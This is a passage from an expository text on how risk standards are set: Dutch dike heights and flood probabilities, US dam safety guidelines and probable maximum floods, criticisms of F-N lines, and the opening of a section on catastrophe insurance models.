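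- Every extra metre divides the yearly flood probability by the same factor, so p = p₀ exp(−αh), where p₀ is the present probability and α measures how quickly it falls. High tides at Hook of Holland had followed this pattern closely since 1888.
- If the sea tops the dike, it destroys everything in the low-lying land behind it, worth D. The expected loss is then pD a year.
- Money earns interest at a rate δ, so a fund that pays out pD every year for ever must hold pD/δ today.

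The total cost to society is the cost of the dike plus that fund:

total cost = I + kh + p₀ exp(−αh) × D/δ

A higher dike raises the middle term and shrinks the last one. The total is lowest where one more sliver of dike costs exactly as much as it saves. Differentiating with respect to h and setting the result to zero gives

k − αpD/δ = 0

and so the best yearly probability is

p = kδ / (αD)

The justified level of flood risk rises with dike costs and interest rates. It falls with the value of the land and with α, because a larger α means that each extra metre of dike reduces the risk more. The fixed cost I affects whether a project is worth starting, but not how high to build once the work begins.

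Suppose a dike costs €100 million per metre, the discount rate is 4 percent, α is 3 per metre, and a flood would do €50 billion of damage. Then

p = (100 million × 0.04) / (3 × 50 billion) ≈ 0.0000267

or about 1 in 37,500 a year. To check this, consider one more centimetre. It costs €1 million and lowers the flood probability by about 3 percent, which cuts the expected loss by €40,000 a year. At 4 percent interest, €40,000 a year for ever is worth €1 million today, so the centimetre just pays for itself and the next one doesn't quite.

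A dike built to withstand a flood with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year would be 44 centimetres lower and €44 million cheaper, but the fund for future losses would have to be about €92 million larger. Under the American standard of a 1 percent annual chance, expected losses on the same land would be €500 million a year. With these building costs, the 1 percent standard would be best only if a flood caused about €133 million of damage. A uniform standard is therefore too weak for some places and too strict for others, unless damage and building costs rise and fall together.

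The best dike height is much less sensitive to the inputs than the best flood probability is. Doubling the estimated damage halves the best probability but adds only 23 centimetres to the dike. This helped because some inputs were uncertain, and Van Dantzig devotes a section of the article to these "doubtful constants". The full model also allows for economic growth and for a dike that sinks relative to the sea by an estimated 0.7 metres a century. Taking the most pessimistic reasonable value for every constant gave a height of 6.73 metres above the reference level, and several more moderate combinations gave about 6 metres.

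The height in this model is the water level at which the dike breaks, which may be lower than its crest. But the model assumes that the dike never fails below that level, and TU Delft's *Optimization Example* notes that it considers only overtopping. The model therefore leaves out failures at ordinary water levels caused by a hidden weakness.

### From 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 10,000

When the Delta Commission applied this method to Central Holland, the most valuable part of the country, it found that the best yearly probability of flooding was 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000. The figure that eventually became law was 1 in 10,000, which is the chance that the sea exceeds a level the dikes must withstand safely. Because this is different from the chance that Central Holland floods, the more than tenfold gap between the figures does not mean that the standard was weakened.

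The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Dutch dikes, and risk hikes* (2004) explains the switch. The Commission knew that the cost-benefit figures were very uncertain. It also expected dikes to have some strength beyond their design level, and a real flood to do less than the maximum damage. In 1960 nobody knew enough about how dikes fail to calculate a flood probability directly, but engineers could design a dike for a given water level.

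The most famous Dutch standard, 1 in 10,000 per year, was influenced by a worst-case scenario as well as by the calculation. The Commission had worked out how high the sea could have risen in 1953 if every contributing factor had been at its worst at the same time. It arrived at 5 metres at Hook of Holland, a level with a yearly probability of about 1 in 10,000 according to the flood statistics. The actual storm reached 3.85 metres (Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp, *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment*).

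The switch assumed that a dike that could safely hold 5 metres of water would not break until the water reached nearly 6 metres, because the 1-in-10,000 and 1-in-125,000 levels are about 80 centimetres apart on the line that Van Dantzig fitted to the tides at Hook of Holland. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection thinks the design rules may have come close to providing this much spare strength, with a real flood probability possibly around 1 in 100,000.

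Standards for the rest of the country were chosen less carefully. For other coastal areas, the Commission compared the possible damage with Central Holland's but ignored the cost of building dikes there. Along the upper Rhine and Meuse, the standard was 1 in 1,250, as a 1993 committee had advised. Kind explains in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* that this committee considered only 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because earlier dike works had so badly damaged the river landscape. The standards became law in 1996. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency estimated that by 2004 the economic value behind the dikes had grown sixfold in 40 years, while the standards had not changed. In the worked example, six times the damage would call for lowering the probability to 1 in 225,000 and raising the dike another 60 centimetres.

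### Kind's new calculation

In 2008, a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, partly because of this growth, but it offered no cost-benefit analysis. Kind, an economist at the Dutch research institute Deltares, reports the results of a nationwide cost-benefit analysis.

The new model had to account for growth, because if the damage from a flood rises every year, a fixed flood probability means an ever larger expected loss. The 2009 paper *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* shows that, under some conditions, the best strategy keeps the expected yearly loss within constant bounds, so the flood probability has to fall over time. Raising a dike by a few millimetres every year is impractical, and much of a project's cost doesn't depend on its size. The best plan is therefore to raise the dike by a large step, let the risk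 rise again, and repeat. Kind proposes a legal standard between the high and low points of this cycle, leaving roughly 20 years to plan the next reinforcement.

The analysis drew on more than 600 simulated floods to estimate damage and deaths. Three of its areas show what determines the result.

| Area | Flood damage in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Damage divided by cost | Best standard |
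|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam (14-3) | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe and neighbouring river land (43) | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen (50) | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

The Betuwe has nearly as much to lose as the area near Rotterdam, but it needs very long dikes, so its best standard is about five times weaker. Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose, but it still deserves a strict standard because its dikes are cheap to improve. Kind finds that the best return period is about 38 times the ratio of damage to cost. This is only a rough guide, since it gives 8,200 years near Rotterdam, where the full model gives 13,700. Van Dantzig's short formula, with the 5.5 percent discount rate that the Dutch government prescribed, gives a similar multiplier of about 42, even though the newer model adds a lot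 to his.

Kind concludes that standards along the Rhine and Meuse were too weak, that many on the coast were relatively strict, and that raising every standard tenfold wasn't worth the cost. Bos and Zwaneveld (2017), in *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands*, credit this work with saving €7.8 billion of investment, because the government tightened standards only in the regions where the benefits exceeded the costs.

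The individual figures are much less certain than that conclusion. Kind's team drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs and found that the 80 percent confidence interval spans a factor of five. For a best estimate of 1 in 2,000, it runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The largest source of uncertainty is damage in 2050. The ranking of areas is much more certain, because many of the errors affect all areas alike. So the analysis was more useful for deciding where the government should spend than for setting the exact level of safety.

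### The 2017 standards

Since January 2017, Dutch law has limited the probability of flooding itself, which depends on the strength of the dikes as well as the height of the water. The law divides the main defences into 234 segments and sets a limit for each on the yearly probability of a flood that causes deaths or substantial economic damage. Three considerations determine each limit.

Everyone behind the defences gets the same minimum protection. The yearly chance that a person who is always at a given place dies in a flood may not exceed 1 in 100,000. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection calculates this chance by multiplying the flood probability by the chance of dying in the flood and, unlike in the earlier levee example, by the share of people who don't get out in time.

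In past floods, about 1 in 100 of the people present died, and up to 1 in 10 died in small, deep polders (low-lying land enclosed by dikes) that fill quickly. If a flood would kill 1 in 100 of the people present and 35 percent of residents leave in time, the highest acceptable flood probability is 0.00001 / (0.01 × 0.65), or about 1 in 650 a year. For a small, deep polder where 1 in 10 would die and nobody can leave in time, it is 1 in 10,000 a year. The whole segment must meet the requirement for its most dangerous neighbourhood.

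The standard for each segment is based on either the level required for minimum protection or the economic optimum from cost-benefit analysis, whichever is stricter. The minimum determines the standard for about a third of the segments.

Officials then drew an F-N curve for the whole country to check the risk of very large disasters. With all defences up to standard, a flood that kills 10,000 people has a yearly probability of about 1 in 100,000, which is within the range the government's technical advisers had suggested. Even so, the standards for six segments in the southwest also reflect how many people a single breach there could kill.

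The resulting limits range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year. The law also sets an alert value for each segment, which the authorities use to decide when to start planning. In South Holland, which includes the area of the original calculation, the limits run from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection believes the new rules are stricter in practice for almost every segment in the country, although some of the province's limits look looser than the old 1 in 10,000. This is mainly because the new rules take account of how long the defences are.

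Meeting the standards will take decades. According to the Delta Programme, the government's long-term plan for flood safety and fresh water, about 80 percent of the 9 million people behind the main defences had the minimum protection in 2020, and about 82 percent will have it by 2029. Everyone should have it by 2050. Most of the defences still fall short of their legal standards, which are often stricter than the minimum.

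### The length effect

A longer dike is more likely to contain a very weak stretch, and so more likely to fail somewhere. Engineers call this the length effect. If the stretches of a segment fail independently, the chance that at least one fails follows from the same formula as the chance of at least one flood in a run of years. With 20 stretches, each with a yearly failure probability of 1 in 200,000, the yearly chance of a breach somewhere in the segment is about 1 in 10,000. An engineer who tested one stretch and applied its probability to the whole segment would underestimate the chance of a flood by a factor of 20.

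The strength of the length effect depends on the cause of failure. High water is much the same along many kilometres of dike, so if it tops one stretch it will probably top the others, and extra length adds little risk. Soil can change completely within a few hundred metres, so the effect is strong for slopes that slide and for piping, in which water seeps under the dike and carries away sand until the dike collapses. Dutch engineers had underestimated piping for years. Kind reports that when a national project calculated real flood probabilities, they were on average two to five times higher than the old legal standards suggested, and piping was an important reason.

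Designers work backwards from the legal limit. Suppose the limit for a segment is a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding a year. They might allot a tenth of that to piping, or 1 in 10,000 for the whole segment. If the ground varies so much that the segment behaves like 20 independent stretches, the chance of failure by piping at any one spot must be no more than 1 in 200,000 a year. A longer segment under the same legal limit needs a sturdier dike, which is why the Dutch tried to avoid very unequal lengths. The segments still range from 0.2 to 47 kilometres, with an average of 15.

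The chance of a flood somewhere in the Netherlands must be at least as high as the probability for the weakest segment. How much higher it is depends on how often segments fail together. Adding up all 234 limits wouldn't give that chance, because one extreme storm can threaten many segments at once.

### Objections to putting a price on safety

Van Dantzig shared some of many people's unease about putting a money value on a death, and he also ran into a practical difficulty. The calculated dike height depends so weakly on the assumed damage that any modest value per life would have raised the dikes by only about a centimetre, which seemed absurd. He therefore tried doubling the material damage to cover deaths, cultural losses and the general shock of a disaster. For the 1953 flood, which caused losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders and killed about 1,800 people, doubling adds roughly a million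 guilders per death, far more than he thought anyone would accept as a general rule. He concluded that the responsible authorities should choose the multiplier, because it couldn't be determined scientifically.

Later analysts surveyed Dutch households, asking them to choose between different levels of safety and cost. The answers implied a value of about €7 million for each death prevented, which Bos and Zwaneveld say is twice the Dutch figure for road deaths. For example, if people would pay €63 a year to cut their own yearly risk of death from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the payment divided by the reduction in risk is €7 million. In Kind's analysis, deaths, injuries and other intangible harms make up about 30 percent of total flood damage. Leaving them all out of the simple formula would change a standard of 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,400, well within the factor-of-five uncertainty.

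The monetary value assigned to a life therefore matters less than one might expect. The 1-in-100,000 minimum is the better reply, because it protects people in poor or thinly populated areas whatever their property is worth. However, no formula sets this minimum. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection says that how safe is safe enough is a social and political question that no calculation can answer.

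Discounting is harder to defend. In the worked example, lowering the rate from 4 to 2 percent halves the best flood probability, from 1 in 37,500 to 1 in 75,000. Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at "a rather haphazardly chosen moment", and used an interest rate only for lack of anything better. Growth reduces the problem, because if the property at risk grows by 2 percent a year and the interest rate is 4 percent, the simple model in effect discounts future losses at only 2 percent. The Dutch also review the standards every twelve years and keep them fixed in between, so a change in the discount rate doesn't immediately alter anyone's protection, though that doesn't show that the chosen rate is right.

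Another problem is that expected values treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €1 billion like a certain loss of €1 million. Most households would pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. Kind adds only 8 percent to material damage to account for this, assuming that the government would compensate people for 75 percent of their losses. At 50 percent compensation, the addition would be 41 percent. Dutch law doesn't oblige the government to pay any predetermined share, so the calculation depends partly on compensation that the government hasn't promised. The study's full report recommended that the government accept that responsibility.

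Some critics reject cost-benefit analysis of flood protection as "economic bookkeeping". The second Delta Committee's report relayed their argument that great works need vision, and that the Netherlands would never have built the dam across the Zuiderzee, a large inlet of the North Sea, if it had decided by costs and benefits. Bos and Zwaneveld answer that Dutch governments use such analysis as only one input to their decisions. They also found a table of costs and benefits in the 1901 draft law to close off the Zuiderzee. The table listed extra safety as a benefit but gave it no monetary value. Parliament approved the works in 1918.

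## How dams are judged safe enough

A dam breach can release a whole reservoir at once, a danger that the river alone doesn't pose. American engineers judge whether that danger is small enough in two ways. Under the older method, a dam must survive the largest flood physically possible at its site, and nobody states how likely that flood is. Under the newer one, the owner estimates the yearly chance that the dam fails for any reason and the number of people who would die, then compares the results with limits. Both methods are in use, and a dam can meet one standard but not the other.

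### The probable maximum flood

A high-hazard dam is one whose failure would probably kill people. The United States has more than 16,000 of them, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024). For more than 75 years, engineers have designed such dams to withstand the flood from the "probable maximum precipitation", the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. The Miami Conservancy District developed the idea after the Great Flood of 1913 in the Ohio valley. Federal agencies standardized the method in the 1940s, when they were building dams quickly.

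Analysts begin with a catalog of extreme storms. Rain gauges often miss the worst of a storm, so surveyors used to go out afterwards and measure the rain caught in any container they could find. They collected more than 400 of these measurements after a storm in July 1942 in a region of Pennsylvania that had no conventional gauges. One reading, from a mason jar in Smethport, showed that 780 millimetres had fallen in four and a half hours.

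The analysts then adjust each storm to the dam's site. Suppose a storm somewhere else dropped 400 millimetres.

1. They judge whether the same storm could have happened over the dam's drainage basin. If so, they move it there on paper, which they call transposition.
2. They ask how much wetter the air could have been. If it held 50 millimetres of water and the most it could have held is 65, they multiply the rain by 65/50, or 1.3, which gives 520 millimetres.
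3. They correct for terrain by comparing the 100-year rainfall at the two places. If it is 150 millimetres where the storm fell and 120 at the dam, they multiply by 0.8, which gives 416 millimetres.

They repeat this for every storm that could plausibly have occurred at the site, and the largest results set the probable maximum precipitation. Hydrologists put that rain into a model of the basin, along with an assumption about how wet the ground already is. The model's output is the probable maximum flood, the flow over time that the dam has to pass safely.

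The first step matters most and relies most on judgement. For much of the eastern United States, the result depends heavily on how far analysts are willing to move the Smethport storm. The second step assumes that rain increases in proportion to the moisture in the air, which observations and models haven't confirmed. The National Academies regard this step as a plausible safety factor without a solid scientific basis.

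### Why the maximum has no probability

The chance of exceeding the estimate would be zero only if it were a true upper limit on rainfall. The National Academies found no compelling evidence that such a limit exists, and storms have exceeded past estimates. Analysts also can't calculate this chance from the storm catalog, because nobody knows which storms are missing from it.

Rough assessments put the yearly chance of a storm exceeding current estimates of the maximum at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. One dam built for the "maximum" could therefore face a larger storm a thousand times as often as another. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 at all 16,000 high-hazard dams, about 1.6 of them a year would face a storm beyond their design. The National Academies round this to two catastrophic failures a year, which they think the public would probably not accept. At 1 in 10 million, there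 would be one about every 600 years.

The calculation counts every such storm as a failure, although a dam may survive a flood somewhat larger than its design flood. The National Academies also call the standard successful. Its record suggests that most dams have design floods closer to the rare end of the range, or can withstand more than they were designed for.

The review's main recommendation is to redefine probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period, rather than as an upper limit. Federal and state agencies would choose the probability. At first, analysts would improve the present method with radar data and computer reconstructions of old storms. Later they would run detailed climate models many times and count how often extreme rain occurs, which the review expects to be possible within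 a decade. Small basins will be the hardest to model because short, local storms cause their worst floods. Half of all high-hazard dams have drainage basins smaller than 20 square kilometres.

The U.S. Code's *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates* already requires the government to plan to update the estimates within six years of the review and at least every ten years after that. If the agencies adopt the new definition, they will have to decide how rare the estimated precipitation should be, a question they could avoid under the old one.

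### Teton and the turn to risk

The probable maximum flood standard covers only floods, but Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976 without one. The dam belonged to the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that supplies water in the western states. Tests before construction had shown that sealing the fractured rock under the dam would take a lot of grout (liquid cement). To use less, the designers dug out the worst rock and filled the trenches with compacted soil. This put erodible soil directly against open cracks. The Bureau's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) recount that nobody immediately saw the danger because the trenches resembled a familiar design.

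The failure led to the bureau's dam safety program and influenced much of later federal policy. Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act in 1978. In 1979 a committee commissioned by the president issued the first federal guidelines for dam safety, which encouraged agencies to develop risk-based methods.

FERC explains that in the late 1970s, officials treated a dam whose failure might kill a few people the same way as one whose failure might kill several thousand, because both were "high hazard". This was another weakness of the existing system, because an owner with hundreds of old dams and a limited budget needs to know which to repair first. The Bureau of Reclamation began using numerical risk estimates in the mid-1990s and issued its first guideline values in 1997.

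### From failure modes to expected deaths

The Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes whose failure could threaten people. For each site, a team first lists the potential failure modes, meaning the specific ways the dam could release its reservoir, and describes each as a sequence of events. In one of the bureau's examples, water seeps through cracked rock at one end of the dam and carries soil into the cracks. Hollows form upstream and downstream and join. Water breaks out on the downstream side, crews fail to stop it, and the crest collapses.

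The team then splits the story into events and estimates the chance of each, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives the yearly chance of the whole sequence:

P(failure) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × P(E₃ given E₁ and E₂) × …

The first event in the event tree is usually a load, such as a high reservoir level, a flood or an earthquake. Its probability is yearly, so the result is an annualized failure probability. For floods and earthquakes, the team divides the loads into ranges, follows a separate branch for each range, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in a breach.

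The probability of each step in a failure sequence has to be estimated given the steps before it. Suppose crews stop nine in ten slow leaks but only half of fast ones. If the sequence already includes fast erosion, the chance that crews fail to stop the leak is 0.5. Using the 0.1 for slow leaks would make that sequence look five times less likely than it is.

Flood and earthquake specialists supply the load probabilities in advance. A panel of engineers estimates most of the other probabilities, starting from 0.5 or a historical frequency and adjusting up or down as they review the evidence. A facilitator challenges unreasonable estimates and can stop the session.

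The bureau estimates deaths using curves fitted to about 60 past floods and dam failures. The share of people killed depends mainly on how violent the flood is and how much warning people get. None of these cases involved the rapid flooding of a very large city, so the bureau sometimes uses simulations for such places. The team then uses the estimated deaths and the failure probabilities to calculate the dam's annualized life loss.

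### The guideline values

The bureau compares these totals with two main values. The annualized failure probability should be below 1 in 10,000, however few people live downstream. The annualized life loss should be below 0.001 deaths a year, or one expected death in a thousand years.

The second value is the stricter one when a failure would kill more than 10 people. At 100 deaths, the failure probability has to be below 1 in 100,000, and at 1,000 deaths below 1 in a million. The guideline gets no stricter beyond that, so a dam that could kill 10,000 people also has a guideline of 1 in a million, which allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times the usual value. The bureau stops there because reducing such small probabilities further costs a great deal, and these dams would compete for money with others that are much more likely to fail. It still expects its engineers to look harder for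 practicable improvements as the possible death toll rises.

The 1 in 10,000 figure comes partly from history. At the time of the Teton disaster, the Bureau of Reclamation's dams had one failure in about 10,300 dam-years (a dam-year is one dam operating for one year). The bureau's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) explains that the aim was to do better than this. One failure is weak evidence, since it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. But larger samples support the figure. One study of American dams in the 1980s found 1.4 failures per 10,000 dam-years, and two studies in 1998 found about 0.8 among dams that had survived their first five years.

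Past failure rates show how much risk people have put up with, which may be more than they would have agreed to. FERC quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's warning that basing standards on those rates risks "enshrining the injustices of the past" in future ones.

In 2022 the bureau added a simpler justification, that a dam at the guideline adds little to the average downstream person's risk of dying. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year from all causes, roughly 90 times the guideline. But most of those deaths are among old people, and the dam would make up a much larger share of a ten-year-old's risk. At any age, though, a person's chance of being killed by the dam failing is lower than the chance that it fails, because most people in the path of past dam failures survived.

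A limit on each dam also implies a failure rate for all the dams together. If all 360 of the bureau's structures were exactly at 1 in 10,000 a year, one would fail about every 28 years. The bureau considered the total risk across its inventory before adopting the limit and was comfortable with it. Many of its dams have a risk well below the guideline.

### One dam with two failure modes

The following dam is invented. Its first failure mode is internal erosion.

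| Event | Chance, given the events above it |
|---|---|
| The reservoir reaches the critical level this year | 0.5 |
| Seeping water starts to carry soil away | 0.01 |
| No filter layer catches the soil | 0.2 |
| The erosion keeps growing | 0.3 |
| Crews fail to stop it | 0.2 |
| The dam breaches | 0.5 |

The product is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000 a year. If the breach would kill 40 people, this failure mode contributes 0.00003 × 40 = 0.0012 expected deaths a year.

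The second is overtopping in a flood. Floods between the 10,000-year and 100,000-year levels have a yearly probability of 0.0001 − 0.00001 = 0.00009, and the team thinks one in ten of them would destroy the dam. Floods beyond the 100,000-year level have a probability of 0.00001, and six in ten would destroy it. The total is

0.00009 × 0.1 + 0.00001 × 0.6 = 0.000015

The reservoir would be fuller, so suppose the breach would kill 120 people on top of those the flood would have killed anyway. This mode contributes 0.0018 deaths a year.

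| | Yearly chance of failure | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | 0.00003 | 40 | 0.0012 |
| Overtopping | 0.000015 | 120 | 0.0018 |
| Total | 0.000045 | | 0.0030 |
| Guideline | 0.0001 | | 0.0010 |

The dam's probability of failure is less than half the guideline's limit, but its annualized life loss is three times the limit. The dam is more likely to fail by erosion than by overtopping, but overtopping is expected to kill more people.

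Suppose the probable maximum flood at this site is the 100,000-year flood, and the owner enlarges the spillway until the dam can pass it safely. The dam now meets the older standard. The risk from overtopping falls to a probability of 0.000006 a year and 0.00072 expected deaths a year, but the risk from erosion is unchanged. The total is 0.00192 expected deaths a year, still nearly twice the guideline. If the owner also builds a filter that cuts the third probability in the erosion table from 0.2 to 0.01, the total falls to 0.00078 and the dam is below both guideline values.

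When modifying a dam, the Bureau of Reclamation has generally aimed for a tenth of the risk the guidelines allow, partly because more people may move in downstream. It may accept a higher risk if the last tenfold reduction would more than double the cost and the money could do more good at another dam.

### The safety case

The bureau requires a dam safety case, a written argument that checks the estimates against the dam's design, construction, condition and behavior so far. It wouldn't rebuild this dam just because the estimate of 0.003 exceeds the guideline of 0.001. A good case can justify leaving a dam alone for now when its estimates are above the guidelines, or working on one when they are below. Engineers recommend a course of action, an advisory team reviews it, and managers decide whether to accept it.

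The case also has to cover confidence, which the bureau distinguishes from uncertainty. Uncertainty is the width of the range around an estimate. Confidence is low if new information could plausibly change the conclusion. Suppose a dam would kill 10 people if it failed, and its failure probability could be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. Confidence is high despite the hundredfold range, because the whole range is far below the guideline. Confidence is low for another dam if the best estimate is twice the guideline and the results of a few test borings could halve or triple that estimate.

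Low confidence in a risk estimate is a reason to investigate. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) gives dams with high risk and high confidence first priority, for repairs or a lower reservoir. Dams with high risk and low confidence come next, and engineers collect data and estimate their risk again. Even a dam that seems safe may need more study if confidence is low. This seems sensible, although it gives an owner who dislikes the estimate a respectable reason to delay. The bureau can partly address that by restricting the reservoir level or increasing monitoring while the studies continue.

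The bureau learned from its own experience to insist on written cases. Its first guidelines came with a warning against treating the values as rigid, but as staff changed, people began recommending action if an estimate was above the guideline value and none if it was below. They set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet, although different teams had produced them in different ways. In several cases a very high estimate fell significantly once engineers looked more closely, as one would expect, because the highest of many rough estimates tend to be too high.

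The Bureau of Reclamation calls it a misuse of risk analysis to save money by removing a standard safety feature because the dam's estimated risk would still be below the guidelines. FERC, which is more flexible, normally accepts full compliance with its engineering standards as evidence that a dam is safe enough. But it will also generally accept a higher risk than those standards would achieve if the owner can reliably show that the dam meets every risk limit.

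Both main guideline values concern breaches, so they do not cover some very serious events. In February 2017 the spillway at Oroville Dam in California was badly damaged. The dam held, but more than 180,000 people had to evacuate and the repairs cost over $1 billion. The bureau now also reviews incidents of this kind, though it has set no numerical limit for them.

### Other agencies' limits

The Army Corps of Engineers, FERC and the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) use almost the same numbers, which come largely from HSE's work in Britain. All three limit the risk to the most exposed person below an existing dam to 1 in 10,000 a year, and draw an F-N line that starts at 1 in 1,000 a year for one death and has a slope of 1. They differ from the bureau, and from each other, on very rare failures that would kill very many people. The table gives the limits for existing dams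 from the Corps's 2014 policy, FERC's 2016 guidelines and ANCOLD's 2003 guidelines, which ANCOLD has since revised.

| Deaths | Bureau of Reclamation | Army Corps and FERC | ANCOLD (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million, case by case | 1 in 100,000 |

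For failures that could kill 1,000 or more people, FERC treats probabilities above 1 in a million as unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. Below that, it has no fixed rule, but weighs the dam's benefits against its risks and scrutinizes how far it can trust the estimate. The Corps puts these failures in a similar special category. The reasoning came from a dam safety committee in New South Wales, which doubted that anyone could estimate probabilities below about 1 in 100,000 with much confidence.

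ANCOLD's flat line at 1 in 100,000 is the most lenient. For a dam that could kill 10,000 people, it allows 0.1 expected deaths a year, a hundred times the usual 0.001. In passages that the Bureau of Reclamation quotes, ANCOLD explains that many old dams were built with very poor technology and can't be brought up to modern standards, so the choice was to accept the flat line or abandon the dams. It set limits ten times stricter for new dams. The flat part of the line therefore reflects what owners can achieve, and is weak evidence of how many deaths people would tolerate.

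### Estimates against the record

All these comparisons depend on estimates based largely on expert judgement. In the summer of 1997 the bureau paid a student to check some of these estimates against historical failure rates. Tatalovich (1998), in *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data*, collected risk assessments for 16 of the bureau's dams. The historical rates came from an earlier study of dams in the western United States, which covered 99 failures in about 297,000 dam-years.

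| Cause of failure | Historical rate, per million dam-years | Average estimate, per million dam-years | Estimate divided by history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtopping | 157 | 47 | 0.3 |
| Piping | 95 | 32 | 0.3 |
| Structural | 35 | 97 | 2.8 |
| Foundation | 19 | 1,340 | 71 |
| Spillway | 9 | 68 | 7.7 |
| Earthquake | 7 | 185 | 27 |
| Sliding | 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The teams put the two most common causes of failure at about a third of their historical rates, and foundation failures at 71 times their historical rate. They also left out some causes. For large earth dams built after 1960, none of the assessments that Tatalovich collected included structural failures, although the historical record does.

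This is weak evidence that the teams were wrong. Each average comes from between 5 and 42 estimates, and Tatalovich found that the averages were fairly close to the historical rates once a few extreme values were removed. A dam with a poor foundation is more dangerous than the average dam, and engineers may have assessed some of these dams first because they were worried about them. The historical record is also limited. At 7 failures per million dam-years, 297,000 dam-years would contain only about two earthquake failures, and a dam near an active fault could face an earthquake larger than any in the record.

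Still, the gaps are larger than the Bureau of Reclamation's current guidelines allow for. The bureau argues that an estimate wrong by a factor of two or three should make little practical difference, since the numbers are only one part of the case. If the estimate for the invented dam were three times too high, the actual life loss would be at the guideline. An error by a factor of 27 or 71 could lead to the money being spent on the wrong dam.

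### The objection to F-N lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that judging a risk by whether its F-N curve crosses a line can give unreasonable and inconsistent answers. This objection would apply even if every estimate were exact.

The inconsistency appears when two risks are combined. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example in which accidents that kill N or more people may happen at most 1/N times a year. One system has an accident that kills 10 people every ten years, and another has one that kills 100 every hundred years, so each is exactly at its limit. Together they should be exactly at the combined limit of 2/N, but they reach only a little over half of it. The frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11 a year against a limit of 0.2,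 and the frequency of those with 100 or more is 0.01 against 0.02.

By the same arithmetic, an owner could hide a real violation by reporting the two systems as one. If both accidents were 1.5 times as frequent, each system would fail its own test, but the combined system would pass, with figures of 0.165 and 0.015 against limits of 0.2 and 0.02.

The line also takes no account of how much of the curve is close to it. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, compares two systems under a limit of 0.01/N. One has a single possible accident that just touches the line, and so 0.01 expected deaths a year. The other touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000. Its expected deaths are

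0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 times as many, yet the line treats the two as equally acceptable. Evans and Verlander would instead minimize the expected harm, and a regulator who thinks large disasters are especially bad could give them extra weight in that sum.

The dam agencies reply that they don't use the lines this way. FERC says its limits are not rigid criteria for declaring a dam safe or unsafe, and the Bureau of Reclamation calls its chart a visual aid "without any deeper mathematical meaning". Treating the lines as guidelines lessens the harm an inconsistent rule can do, but it doesn't make the rule consistent. The bureau's spreadsheet years also show how easily people turn a guideline into a rule.

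A better reply is that these agencies also limit the annualized life loss, which adds up correctly when risks are combined. The bureau uses that limit and doesn't draw an F-N curve. FERC and the Corps use both, but the F-N line is redundant as a test. If accidents with N or more deaths have a yearly probability of F, they contribute at least F × N to the annualized life loss. A dam with less than 0.001 expected deaths a year must therefore have F below 0.001/N for every N, which puts it under the line.

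This defence works only for a slope of 1. With a steeper line, like the Dutch one for hazardous installations, a site can fail even if its expected deaths are low. Such a line also implies a very strong aversion to large accidents. Høj calculates that if one death counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 2 makes an accident with 1,000 deaths count as a loss of 7 trillion.

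## How catastrophe insurers choose a return period

Unlike a dam owner, who can strengthen a dangerous dam, an insurer can do nothing about a hurricane, so it tries to have enough money to pay the claims. In the European Union, insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. This allows a company to fail 50 times as often as the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline allows a dam to fail, but the two failures have different consequences.

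### From a storm to an exceedance curve

Past claims tell an insurer a lot about hailstorms and very little about the worst hurricane that could hit Miami. For rare disasters, insurers rely on catastrophe models, which simulate events that could happen but mostly never have. Darr, Kaminski and Waller (2026), in *Broker Overview*, explain how the models work. The three work for Guy Carpenter, a broker of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. A model runs in this order:

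1. It generates a catalog of physically plausible storms, earthquakes and other events. The catalog behind Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) covers 100,000 simulated years.
2. It places each event on a map of the insured property, using each building's location, construction, age and rebuilding cost.
3. It applies a damage function, which converts the wind speed or shaking at a building into the share of its value destroyed.
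4. It applies the policy terms, such as deductibles and limits, to find what the insurer pays.
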